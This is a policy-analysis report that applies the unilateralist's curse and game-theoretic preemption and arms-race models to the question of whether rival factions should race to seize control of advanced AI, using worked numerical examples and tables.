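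An actor in the model can correct its judgement in the same way. Its decision matters only if nobody else is going to act, so it should ask what the project is worth if all the others have judged it harmful. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, a LessWrong post, shows how much this can change a decision. In its simpler version of the model, a project is equally likely to be good or bad, and each actor receives a hint that is right, say, 75% of the time. Suppose there are five actors, all of whom intend to follow their hints, and one receives a favourable hint. If nobody else is going to act, the other four must have received unfavourable hints. One of those cancels the favourable hint, and the remaining three make the odds 27 to 1 that the project is bad. The actor should hold back, even though its own evidence was encouraging and it has not spoken to anyone.

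If everyone follows this reasoning, nobody ever acts, and an actor can no longer infer anything about the others' hints from their inaction. It should then trust its own hint again, which restarts the argument. Each actor can escape this circle by acting on a favourable hint only some of the time. With fifteen actors and the same 75% accuracy, the right frequency is about 15%. A harmful project then goes ahead about 43% of the time, by the post's formulas, compared with 99% if everyone simply followed their hints. Rational caution therefore helps, but consulting the others helps much more, since a majority vote among the fifteen would approve a harmful project less than 2% of the time.

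Actors who have numerical estimates can require a higher estimate before acting, instead of acting at random. To calculate how high, Bostrom and colleagues assume that the values of possible projects are themselves normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A lone actor should then go ahead with any positive estimate. Two actors should each require an estimate of at least 0.54, and four should each require at least 1.

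An actor whose estimate is 0.54 should expect a true value of only 0.27, because projects average zero and the estimate is no more reliable than that background knowledge. If the other actor's estimate is below 0.54, the expected value falls to zero, which is why the threshold is 0.54. With four actors, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 cuts the chance that somebody carries out a project worth −1 from 50% to 9%, while a project worth +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time.

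Well-meaning actors would have no reason to break such a rule, so they need no treaty or police to enforce it. *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2012) proved that if the actors have the same goals and the same chances of seeing each piece of evidence, none of them can do better by deviating alone from the best strategy they can all follow. The proof does not cover rivals, because they want different outcomes.

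Real people tend to correct too little. *Cursed Rationalizability (2026)* reproduces results from Holt and Sherman's 1994 bidding experiments. People bid 3.78 on average, while a fully rational bidder would have offered about 3. In a version designed to produce underbidding, they bid 0.74 when the rational bid was about 1. Companies with money at stake may do better, since the LessWrong post cites a study that found impressively rational bidding by firms in federal auctions.

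Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *It Only Takes One*, tested the unilateralist's curse in eight experiments with 1,518 people, including elected policymakers, judges and AI researchers. Participants often acted when they expected acting to be only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. But they also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which made them act less often when few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. A contest for advanced AI has few contenders and very high stakes, so the curse might be weaker there than the formula implies. But a leader who feels just as responsible for what a rival does would have little reason to be so reluctant to act.

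### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity for people trying to serve the common good. When any one of them could act alone, each should be less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the group's bias towards acting. The paper describes three ways to follow the principle.

The simplest remedy is for the actors to share all their evidence and deliberate together. This may be slow or expensive, and the actors may not even know who the others are. Sometimes sharing the evidence is itself dangerous, as when scientists disagree about whether to publish the recipe for a virus. People can also still disagree after hearing all the same facts.

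Alternatively, each actor can adjust its own belief, as in the threshold calculation. It can do this without talking to anybody, but it needs to know roughly how many others could act and how reliable their estimates are. The authors doubt that people can usually do the calculation, and the value of a real project is seldom a single number.

The last way is to defer in action while keeping one's own opinion, which the authors call "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would help, because the decision no longer automatically falls to the most optimistic person. The authors prefer rules that people might accept: following existing laws and customs that discourage acting alone, holding a majority vote, or, if no vote is possible, acting only if one expects that a majority would approve. They also cite the American microbiologists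 who agreed in 1974 to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced guidelines for the work.

The table applies the model's assumptions to five actors. For each rule, it shows how often they would carry out a harmful project and how often they would carry out an equally beneficial one.

| Rule that all five follow | Project worth −1 goes ahead | Project worth +1 goes ahead |
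|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 58% | over 99% |
| One arbitrarily chosen actor decides | 16% | 84% |
| Each acts only if its estimate is above about 1.13 | 8% | 95% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| They average their estimates and act if the result is positive | 1% | 99% |

Voting does nearly as well as pooling all the evidence, but somebody has to decide who votes. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among those able to act would exclude the millions of people whom the project might affect. It would also exclude anyone who never acquired the means to carry out the project because they thought it was a bad idea. A country that declined to build advanced AI because of the danger would have no say in a vote among those that had built it. Deferring to the law also works less well between countries, because where no international law covers a project, the nation that views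 it most favourably is the most likely to permit it.

### Spoiling

The same bias can prevent good things from happening. Some undertakings need everyone's cooperation, so any one participant can block them by refusing. Bostrom and his co-authors call this spoiling. In their example from Norse mythology, the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. Only one giantess refuses, and Baldr has to stay in the underworld.

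Mathematically, this is the original problem with the signs reversed. Suppose a joint undertaking is worth +1 and any participant will refuse if it estimates the value to be negative. Each participant wrongly refuses 16% of the time. Because the most pessimistic estimate determines the outcome, four participants will defeat the undertaking half the time, although all of them want what is best. The remedy is also reversed, so a participant should go along with the others even when its own estimate is somewhat negative.

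*The Heckler's Veto Is Also Subject to the Unilateralist's Curse*, another LessWrong post, applies this to censorship. A writer who publishes something that others consider harmful acts alone, and so does a reviewer who single-handedly blocks publication. The curse is therefore not always an argument for inaction. Joint restraint, in which rival factions each hold back on condition that the others do, needs everyone's cooperation. Under the principle of conformity, a faction should hesitate to break such an arrangement merely because it has more doubts than the rest.

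Some refusals come from self-interest rather than honest error. Each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution, and the authors accept that some vetoes reflect national interests rather than different views of the common good. A veto also may not prevent the action, since countries can often go ahead without the Council, as a comment on the censorship post points out.

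### Whether acting alone has done more good than harm

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history seems to count against their argument, because much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks and dissidents whom their contemporaries opposed. A difficult case for them is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of the officials with access to the papers presumably thought that leaking them would be wrong, so Ellsberg would have kept quiet if he had imagined a vote among those officials and followed the result.

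*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, takes this objection much further. It adds Stanislav Petrov, Oskar Schindler, Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman to the list of people who did good by defying others. It also argues that conformity, loyalty, punishment and the difficulty of finding better ways of doing things already hold people back, so a general principle of conformity would only slow progress. The post accepts that sharing weapons technology calls for particular caution, but argues that people already understand its harms and that altruists acting alone are a minor part of the problem.

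The authors answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, especially if the successes were rarer but more spectacular. Their own examples include Thomas Austin, who started a rabbit plague in Australia by releasing a dozen or two rabbits in 1859. They think it may be too soon to judge others, such as Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who set off the British atomic bomb project because he feared a German bomb. For Ellsberg's case, they suggest imagining a wider vote that includes the public, many of whom might have wanted to see the papers.

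Their main answer is that the curse can be real even if acting alone has done good on balance. If people in the past were far too deferential to authority, a bias towards acting alone would have brought them closer to the right amount of independence. This is a large concession, because it means the principle helps only where other pressures do not already make people too cautious. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, compared correcting only one of two opposite biases to wearing a new boot on one foot and an old moccasin on the other.

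Several of the historical cases also do not fit the model. Slaveholders' disagreement with Harriet Tubman did not come from random errors in estimating the common good, and commenters on the forum post make a similar point about Galileo's opponents and Ellsberg's colleagues. The cases also give little support to seizing control of AI. Ellsberg gave the public information and left everyone free to respond, whereas a successful seizure would take away other people's power to respond.

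In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument but thinks institutions already limit the curse in much of ordinary life. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should send it on for testing, because later stages exist to catch the dangers. A market benefits from entrepreneurs who back ideas that most people think worthless, even though most of those ideas fail. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where such safeguards are missing: with small risks of extreme disaster, in poorly regulated areas and with new technologies. He names future AI as an example of all three.

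### What the model takes for granted

In the model, a project has the same value whoever carries it out. For example, sulphate particles cool the planet by the same amount whichever nation releases them. But the preemption argument depends on the claim that control of advanced AI would be worth much more if one faction had it than if another did.

Bostrom and his co-authors also assume that everyone wants the common good and that they disagree only about how to achieve it. Selfish actors may do harm without misjudging anything. Actors who sincerely believe that they serve the common good can also do harm by following the principle of conformity. The 2013 version describes a cartel of mafia bosses who believe this about themselves. If they followed the principle, their cartel would hold together and everyone else would be worse off.

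The model also assumes that if all the actors hold back, things stay as they were, so zero is the natural dividing line between acting and not acting. Anyone who makes the preemption argument rejects this assumption.

The independence of the errors matters too. If several governments rely on the same faulty intelligence, they will tend to make the same mistake, and neither voting nor averaging their estimates will correct it.

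Bostrom and colleagues come closest to describing a contest when they vary their geoengineering example. Five nations could each carry out a project that would affect the whole world. Four agree to hold a majority vote among the five and to abide by the result. The fifth wants to vote but is determined to go ahead whatever the outcome. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that it might be unfair to let the fifth nation influence the others' decisions when it will not give up its own freedom, and that excluding it might encourage nations to accept such votes. They leave open whether to exclude it, and do not discuss what the other four should do if they expect the fifth to go ahead. On their assumptions, that expectation would make little difference, because the project has the same value whichever nation carries it out. A faction that fears what the fifth nation would do with the power has a further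 reason to act first, which is not part of the model.

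## How rivalry changes the curse

If a faction in a contest for advanced AI waits, someone else may take control first. Supporters of preemption can therefore argue that the unilateralist's curse does not apply to them. Critics can answer that the same errors still occur, but now in each faction's beliefs about the threat, the rival and itself.

### The case that rivalry breaks the curse

Bostrom and colleagues assume that a project's value does not depend on who carries it out, but in a contest for control it clearly does. A defender of preemption may say that control by a democracy and control by a dictatorship are different projects, and that only one party could carry out each. On this view the curse does not apply, because it requires several actors considering the same project, though a lone actor can still misjudge.

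Caution also has smaller drawbacks in the original model than in a contest. In the original model, somebody will probably carry out a good project even if everyone is careful, and it makes no difference who does. In a contest, if a careful government refrains from seizing control and a reckless one does not, the careful government's restraint helps to decide who rules.

Holding back is not neutral either, because its expected outcome gets worse as a rival becomes more likely to seize control. If somebody were certain to seize control, a faction would have reason to act whenever its own rule would be better than the rival's. People who argue from the inevitability of superintelligence often seem to have this case in mind. But somebody could build superintelligence without anybody gaining control that others cannot contest, so superintelligence may be inevitable even if a seizure of control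 is not.

The last argument is that only some actors will follow the principle of conformity. It is meant for people who are "acting out of concern for the common good", and others will ignore it. In the geoengineering example, partial compliance still helps, because each nation that withdraws leaves one fewer that might go ahead by mistake. But if four out of five factions withdraw from a contest for control, the fifth can take power unopposed, and if that faction has the fewest scruples, the principle has helped the worst candidate.

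### Where the errors go

The point about the baseline changes less than it seems to. A faction can simply subtract the value of holding back from the value of seizing control. If a world without a seizure is worth 100, the faction's rule 60 and the rival's rule 0, the difference is

60 − 100(1 − q) = 100q − 40.

This value corresponds to V* in the original model. It is negative when the threat probability, q, is below 0.4, but a faction that overestimates q by enough will mistake a harmful seizure for a good one. If several such factions could act, the most alarmed one decides for all of them, just as the most optimistic nation did.

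The point about obedience is a good objection to giving up the option of acting altogether, or to holding a vote that reckless actors can ignore. It is a much weaker objection to raising the threshold for acting. A faction that requires a threat probability of 0.5 instead of 0.4 will still act against a rival that is almost certain to seize control. It will hesitate more only in doubtful cases, where errors matter most.

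The curse would disappear if only one decent faction could forestall the rival, though that faction could still be wrong. But a faction does not become the only potential actor by regarding itself as the only good one. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and the founders of Anthropic have all justified building advanced AI by pointing to developers they trusted less, and the American government has its own reasons for wanting to lead. None of them has tried to seize control, but they show that more than one actor can think it has a special duty to develop advanced AI first.

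When several factions do this calculation, each can overestimate the threat, think the rival worse than it is, or think too well of its own rule. Tan calls acting on a belief in one's own greater safety "benevolent preemption". All three errors favour acting, and a faction may make more than one. Joseph Rotblat, whose fear of a German bomb set off Britain's own project, later left the Manhattan Project. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he had come to believe that he had misjudged both sides, overestimating the German threat and underestimating how likely the United States was to use the bomb offensively.

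The errors could be large. Rendall and colleagues expect countries to disagree about how AI affects the balance of power, because assessments of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. They add that a country could enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already compromised its systems. Two governments might then go to war, each thinking it had a good chance of winning.

### Five factions and one outsider

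An example invented for this report shows how much the errors could matter. In it, rule by any of five factions would be worth 60, rule by the single outsider they fear would be worth 0, and a world where no one seizes control would be worth 100. The action threshold is therefore a 0.4 probability that the outsider seizes control. The true probability is 0.25, so holding back is worth 75, seizing control is worth only 60, and none of the five should act.

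Each faction estimates the threat separately, with a normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. A faction will wrongly seize control if it overestimates the threat by more than 0.15, which happens 6.7% of the time. With five factions, there is a 29% chance that at least one will do so. The highest of the five estimates is about 0.37 on average. Among factions that act, the average estimate is 0.44, so a faction that seizes control will sincerely believe that the threat is well above the threshold.

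So far the factions have known exactly how good they and the outsider would be. Now suppose they make random errors in judging this, with a standard deviation of 10 points for themselves and 20 for the outsider. Nobody is biased, but each faction now acts wrongly about 16% of the time, and the group's risk doubles to 58%.

A consistent bias does more damage. If each of the five factions rates its own rule at 70 instead of 60, its threshold for acting falls to 0.3. It then needs to overestimate the threat's probability by only 0.05 to act, and the chance that at least one faction acts is 84%. The table shows the results for these and two further cases, all with a true threat probability of 0.25.

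| How the five factions decide | Chance that a given faction acts | Chance that at least one acts |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.40, errors about the threat only | 6.7% | 29% |
| The same, with random errors about themselves and the outsider as well | 16% | 58% |
| Each rates itself 70, so the threshold is 0.30 | 31% | 84% |
| Threshold raised to 0.48, errors about the threat only | 1% | 5% |
| Each rates itself 70 but raises its threshold by the same 0.08, to 0.38 | 10% | 40% |

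Raising the threshold to about 0.48 brings the group's risk down to 5%. The principle of conformity recommends this correction, and it works well against random errors. It does much less for factions that overrate themselves, because they allow for the number of others who might act but start from a threshold that is already too low.

The higher threshold also has a drawback when the threat is real. If the true threat probability is 0.6, holding back is worth only 40, so somebody should act. A lone faction would miss the danger 2% of the time with a threshold of 0.4 and about 12% of the time with 0.48. If five factions make independent errors, all of them would miss it only about once in 50,000 cases at the higher threshold, so caution does almost no harm, as in the original model. It doesn't matter which of them acts, because all five are equally good.

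But caution becomes risky if the five factions rely on the same intelligence, because they will then make the same error and the chance that nobody acts goes back up to 12%. They also need the correction less, since with one shared estimate they will raise a false alarm only 6.7% of the time. The same risk arises if four of the five lack the means to stop the outsider. A faction therefore has to know how many others could act and how independent their judgements are. If it assumes there are many independent watchers when there is only one, its caution could let the outsider win.

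Other pressures may already be holding factions back. Rendall and colleagues think that policymakers without experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, which would make them less likely to start a preventive war over it. If all five factions underestimate the threat for this reason, a higher threshold would add to their mistake. That would change if AI systems visibly began to improve themselves. Rendall and colleagues think governments might then risk even nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

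### When the five fear one another

Now remove the outsider and let the five factions fear each other. Each rates itself at 60 and the other four at 0, so it calculates the same threshold of 0.4. In fact all five would govern equally well. The true value of V_rival is therefore 60, and the true threshold is

(100 − 60) / (100 − 60) = 1.

No seizure is justified, because seizing first makes the world no better if another faction is certain to seize control, and makes it worse if there is any chance that nobody will. With a threat probability of 0.25, holding back is worth 90 and seizing control 60. A needless seizure therefore loses 30 points, twice as much as when the outsider was a real tyrant. Even if the factions estimated the threat perfectly, they would still seize control at a threat probability of 0.5, when they should not.

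Raising the threshold to 0.48 helps little, because the right threshold is more than twice as high. Averaging the factions' estimates of the threat would not correct what they think of each other. If one faction really would govern at 60 and the others at 40, it should act only if the probability of the threat is at least 0.67, so acting at 0.5 would be wrong even though it is the best of the five.

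A vote, however, works surprisingly well. If the five vote on whether a particular faction should take control, that faction votes yes and the other four, who think it would be a tyrant, vote no. Every proposal rightly fails by four to one, because the factions prejudiced against the candidate outvote the one prejudiced in its favour. But a faction that rates the others at 0 will not want to be bound by their votes, since it will regard itself as scrupulous and the majority as dangerous. It may then behave like the fifth nation that wants a vote but means to go ahead anyway.

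### What the others' restraint shows

A faction that has received an alarming estimate can learn from the other factions' inaction. Suppose the five factions that fear an outsider start out thinking the threat probability is equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.5. One faction estimates it at 0.42, which favours the higher figure by about 3 to 1. But the other four have made their own estimates and held back, using a threshold of 0.4 for action. All four would hold back 76% of the time if the probability were 0.25, but less than once in a thousand times if it were 0.5. Their inaction therefore favours the lower figure by about 1,200 to 1, which easily outweighs the faction's own evidence.

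The inference gets weaker if the others are more cautious. If all four use a threshold of 0.48, their inaction favours the lower figure by only about 30 to 1. Their inaction is no evidence if they have promised never to act or are unable to, and it is weak evidence if they all read the same intelligence report or would not mind the outsider winning. A faction should therefore ask whether the others would have acted if they had been as worried as it is.

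Rotblat's case shows how silence can mislead. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. He correctly assumed that other scientists were doing similar experiments. Bostrom and colleagues think it plausible that others also kept quiet because they feared the consequences. If so, their silence gave no reason to think that a bomb was impossible.

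When the silent parties are themselves the feared rivals, continued silence can make them look more dangerous. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) studies two competitors who are each improving an invention in secret. The first to patent gains an advantage and ends the race. Improvements arrive at random and are never lost, and waiting costs money. Each competitor can see that the other has not yet patented anything, but not how far it has got.

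In the equilibria studied, each competitor patents its invention once it is worth more than a certain amount, and this amount falls over time. Early in the race, the other side has probably made little progress, so waiting seems fairly safe. Later, the other side has probably accumulated improvements and may need just one more before it files. The longer neither side files, the more each fears being beaten and the less valuable an invention it is willing to patent. In a contest for AI, the comparable mistake would be to attempt a seizure with a less capable or less well-tested system.

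The two inferences differ because the uncertainty is about different things. In the example of the outsider, the four silent factions have information about a danger that threatens everyone, and their inaction suggests they do not think it serious. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's race, the uncertainty is about the silent party's own progress, which can only increase. A government trying to judge China's intentions could learn much less from China's own silence than from the calm of third countries that would also suffer from Chinese domination.

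Competitors move even sooner when they can see each other's progress. Hopenhayn and Squintani find that the race then unravels at once, because each becomes willing to patent early in case the other does, which makes the other willing to patent earlier still. Secrecy slows this down by leaving each unsure whether the other is close. This complicates the advice to share all the evidence. Factions can correct each other's errors by pooling what they know about a common danger, but they may frighten each other into acting if they also reveal how close they are to winning.

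The model assumes exactly two competitors, who know about each other and whose progress follows the same known pattern. The first to move always gains more than the second, and no move can cause a catastrophe that harms both. The competitors also cannot make an agreement. A team that pooled its information and shared the gains would keep waiting at points where late-stage rivals would move. In the early stages, rivals are sure to move sooner than a team only if one side's success does not reduce the value of the other's invention. That condition would not hold for a seizure of control, which harms the losers, so the model supports the claim that rivals move too soon more firmly for the late stages of a contest than for the early ones.

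A faction may not know whether it has a rival. *Potential competition in preemption games* (Bobtcheff and Mariotti, 2012) models competitors who appear at random, secret times and reveal themselves only by moving. Silence may then mean that a rival is preparing or that there is no rival. In the model, the intensity of competition does not simply rise or fall over time, so a long silence does not always justify more fear.

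Factions also draw conclusions from rivals who stay in a race. *Competitive experimentation with private information* (Moscarini and Squintani, 2010) models two firms pursuing an invention that may not be feasible. Each firm begins with some private evidence about how promising the project is, pays to continue, and cannot return once it has quit. Each takes the other's staying in as a sign that the other's evidence was good. When one quits, the other realises that the quitter's evidence was worse than it had thought, and may quit at once and regret not having left earlier. Moscarini and Squintani call this the survivor's curse.

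They give the example of "fifth generation" computers, machines designed to do many calculations at once. Japan, the United States, Britain and a European research programme all pursued them in the 1980s. The competing teams gave up at the start of the 1990s, after the few machines they had built failed commercially.

The survivor's curse matters for premise 1, which depends partly on whether anyone can gain a decisive strategic advantage from AI. If each government takes the other's spending as evidence that such an advantage is possible, both may have little evidence of their own. The firms in the model stay only for the chance of a prize, but governments may also stay because they fear losing, which would make their persistence even weaker evidence that the prize exists.

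In Moscarini and Squintani's model, a pessimistic firm may also err by quitting too soon and regret it when its rival carries on, which they call a quitter's curse. An earlier draft, *Competitive Experimentation with Private Information* (2007), found that the total amount of research can be too low if society values early results highly enough. Private information therefore does not always produce too much racing. But a faction that wrongly seizes control does far more harm than a firm in these models, which loses only money by staying too long.

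### Refusing to hold back together

The factions might instead try to agree on joint restraint. Any one of them could prevent this by refusing, so the outcome depends on the faction most suspicious of the others.

Suppose five factions have such an agreement, and leaving it is justified only if the chance that somebody is secretly preparing a seizure exceeds 0.4. The true chance is 0.25, and each faction estimates it with the same errors as before. All five ought to stay, but there is a 29% chance that at least one will leave. If they review the agreement every year with fresh estimates, the chance that it collapses within five years is 82%. Real errors probably persist from year to year, which would lower the figure, but an agreement that everyone has good reason to keep could still easily fail.

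Acting alone and spoiling a joint effort usually call for opposite corrections, but here the corrections agree because the joint effort is to hold back. A faction that leaves both spoils the agreement and clears the way for a seizure, so for both reasons it should require stronger evidence before leaving. If the five factions leave only when their estimates exceed 0.48, the agreement has about a 77% chance of lasting five years.

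Some factions may gain more from racing, so not every refusal is an error of this kind. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models countries that must choose between pausing completely and racing towards superintelligence with a 15% risk of catastrophe. Racing's appeal depends on how much the winner gains over the loser, while losing control of the technology would harm both. The paper argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. If this is right, a country that refuses one may be misjudging its own interests, for instance by overestimating its chance of winning. The paper also observes that greater certainty about what superintelligence requires could encourage a confident leader to race.

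Bostrom and colleagues suggest that anyone about to spoil an undertaking should consider what it is worth if everyone else wants to go ahead. This advice is less useful when the worry is cheating. A faction secretly preparing a seizure has a strong reason to want the others to stay in the agreement, so its support is not evidence of good faith. The support of a third faction, which would also suffer if someone cheated, is better evidence. An agreement between only the United States and China has no third party, so each has to judge the other without that evidence.

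A suspicious faction also risks more than a reluctant participant in an ordinary project, because it may lose everything at once if it stays in the agreement and somebody is cheating. It can reasonably refuse to rely on the others' word, and if the evidence of cheating were strong, the principle of conformity would not make refusing irrational.

Better information would protect the agreement more than greater tolerance would. If inspections halved the size of the errors, the chance that at least one faction would wrongly leave in a given year would fall from 29% to less than 1%, even with the threshold at 0.4. But inspections also reveal how far each faction has got, and Hopenhayn and Squintani's results suggest this could be dangerous while the factions are still racing. The factions would therefore be safer if they stopped racing before opening their laboratories to each other, though each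 will be reluctant to stop until it has seen inside the others'.

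## What happens when every faction reasons the same way

In the examples so far, the threat probability had a true value, such as 0.25, which factions estimated well or badly. That is reasonable for an outsider whose plans are settled. But a rival may be following the preemption argument too, in which case each side acts if it expects the other to act. The threat probability then depends partly on the reasoning that uses it as a premise, and it can rise to certainty without either side misjudging anything.

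### How a small fear grows

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational opponents could frighten each other into war even if both understood their situation. He described a "multiplier" effect in which a small chance of attack grows as each side allows for the other's fear, and then for the other's fear of its own fear. His book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) includes the paper and a model in which the danger starts with the possibility of a false alarm.

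*Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'*, a forum post, illustrates the logic with two gunslingers. Whoever shoots second will probably die, so even if neither wants a fight, each should shoot if they suspect that the other is about to, or that the other suspects the same of them. Two countries that could both retaliate after a nuclear attack are much safer, because striking first gains them little. Factions that expect AI to give the winner a decisive strategic advantage are in the gunslingers' position, because they expect that the loser could not retaliate.

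In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed a slower version of this problem, the security dilemma. When a country buys weapons for defence, its neighbours feel less safe and arm too, which leaves everyone worse off. Jervis compared this to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Both would prefer the stag, but a hunter who doubts the other will go after the rabbit. Similarly, each country would most like nobody to arm, but would rather arm than be the only one without weapons. Jervis thought governments fell into this spiral because they did not understand it.

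Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, showed that understanding an arms race may not be enough to prevent one. In their model, each of two governments knows how willing it is to arm but not how willing the other is. Almost every government would be happiest if nobody armed, but a tiny fraction are committed aggressors, which arm whatever the other does. The most nervous of the peaceful governments arm because their opponent might be an aggressor. Slightly calmer governments then arm because their opponent might be either an aggressor or a nervous government, and the fear spreads to calmer and calmer ones. Under some conditions, the only equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side would want to change alone) is one in which both governments are certain to arm, even though both are almost certainly peaceful.

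### Two factions with private thresholds

In an example invented for this report, two factions decide at the same time whether to try to seize control. Each acts if the chance that the other will act is above its own threshold. Neither can see the other's threshold, but both know it is equally likely to be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.7. A faction with a threshold below zero wants control for its own sake and will act even if it is sure that the other won't. The chance that a given faction is of this kind is 0.1/0.8, or 12.5%.

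Each faction therefore puts the chance that the other will act at 0.125 or more. Any faction with a threshold below 0.125 then has reason to act, which raises the chance to (0.125 + 0.1)/0.8, or 0.28. Factions with thresholds below 0.28 now have reason to act too, and so on. The table shows these steps for this case and for one in which thresholds range from −0.1 to 1.5.

| Step in the reasoning | Chance that a faction acts, thresholds −0.1 to 0.7 | Chance that a faction acts, thresholds −0.1 to 1.5 |
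|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Final value | 1 | 0.17 |

In the first case, both factions are certain to act after five steps of reasoning, although seven in eight factions would have held back if they had been sure the other would too. A government could go through all five steps in one meeting, before its rival had done anything.

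In the second case the chance settles at 1/6. Some factions now have thresholds above 1, so they would hold back even if they were certain that the rival would act, perhaps because they expect an attempt to end in disaster. When the expected chance of an attack rises by one percentage point, the share of factions that would attack rises by only 0.625 points, so each increase is smaller than the last. In the first case the share rises by 1.25 points, so the increases grow.

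The number of committed aggressors matters much less than how widely the factions' thresholds are spread. If thresholds ranged from −0.01 to 0.79, only one faction in eighty would be committed, but the chance would still climb to 1, in fourteen steps instead of five. If they ranged from −0.2 to 1.4, one faction in eight would be committed, as in the first case, but the chance would stop at one third.

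Shared reasoning therefore leads to a race only when enough factions are easily alarmed. Even if every faction could make the preemption argument, many might need far more than a suspicion before they acted on it. But the argument itself can make them willing to act on weaker evidence, by persuading them that the rival is uniquely terrible, not merely a bad government. If enough factions come to believe this, a race becomes more likely.

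Fear of aggression does not always make a side more aggressive, either. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, found that it does when conflict would do little damage and moving first is a large advantage. Otherwise, a side that expects a fight is more inclined to back down. Believers in a decisive strategic advantage think moving first would be a very large advantage, but a conflict between nuclear powers would do serious damage.

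### What talking can do

In their 2004 paper, Baliga and Sjöström found a way for promises not to arm to work without enforcement, even though an aggressor also wants its opponent disarmed and will promise peace. They explain it with three kinds of government. A normal government arms only if it is almost sure that its opponent will. A very tough one always arms. A fairly tough one mainly wants to do whatever its opponent does, so it has the most to gain from learning what its opponent will do.

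In their equilibrium, the fairly tough government talks like a hawk. This makes its opponent more likely to arm, but both sides then know what to expect. The normal and the very tough governments both talk like doves. When both sides talk like doves, a normal government knows that its opponent is not one of the fairly tough ones, through which fear would have spread. It only has to worry that its opponent is very tough. If very tough governments are rare enough, talking reduces the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero.

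Real negotiations have gone less smoothly. Baliga and Sjöström recall that Winston Churchill proposed that Britain and Germany pause battleship building in 1913, and that Germany refused. In 1935 Hitler signed an agreement limiting his fleet to 35% of Britain's, but he did not intend to keep it. The test ban treaty of 1963 succeeded, possibly because both the United States and the Soviet Union meant what they said.

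Talk also fails if a side would gain so much by moving first that it would attack even if it were sure the other would not. This is a prisoner's dilemma: each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would be better off at peace. In the preemption argument, control of advanced AI may be a large enough prize to create this situation. But trying to win it may bring dangers that a surprise attack on a neighbour does not, and formal models of an AI race differ mainly in how they treat those dangers.

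### Models of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is an early model in which several teams choose how careful to be. Care slows a team down, and the winner's level of care determines the chance of disaster. Disaster can become more likely when there are more teams, or when teams more strongly dislike the prospect of a rival winning. The danger also rises when teams know more about each other's abilities, because a team that finds itself level with a rival has a reason to cut corners. This is consistent with Baliga and Sjöström's model, where talk helps because governments learn about each other's intentions rather than their abilities, and it is reassuring to learn that a rival is peaceful.

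The teams in that model are already racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a prisoner's dilemma to represent the usual argument that countries have to race. Two countries get 3 points each if neither races and 2 each if both do, but a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0. Each country therefore scores higher by racing, whatever the other does. They reject this picture, partly because it leaves out how dangerous a race would be for the winner.

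In the RAND report *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) put that danger into the model. Two countries each choose between a normal and an accelerated pace, and exactly one of them will develop AGI. The winner gets A and the loser gets a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning, but a country at the normal pace beats an accelerating rival with probability x, which is below 0.5. If either country accelerates, both lose an amount, c, which stands for dangers such as losing control of the AI.

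Accelerating alone increases a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, restraint by both is stable. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25, the gain is 20. The table shows what a country can expect in this example when c is 10 and when it is 30.

| Shared cost | Neither accelerates | It accelerates alone | Only its rival accelerates | Both accelerate |
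|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| 30 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 30 |

With a cost of 30, a country that trusts its rival to hold back should do the same, since it gets 60 instead of 50. But if it expects the rival to accelerate, it should accelerate too, since it gets 30 instead of 10. A race is also stable, however large the cost, because one accelerating country does all the damage and a second adds none. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the result could change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one. They conclude that countries need ways to verify each other's restraint.

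They also consider a longer contest in which AGI may arrive in any round and the countries earn something from AI in the meantime. Suppose the shared cost is 10, which would make a single round a prisoner's dilemma. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint can still last, provided a country earns at least 1.1 more per round by holding back than by accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn at least 10 more. Such restraint gets harder as AGI approaches, and it may be hard from the start, since faster progress probably brings AI companies more income.

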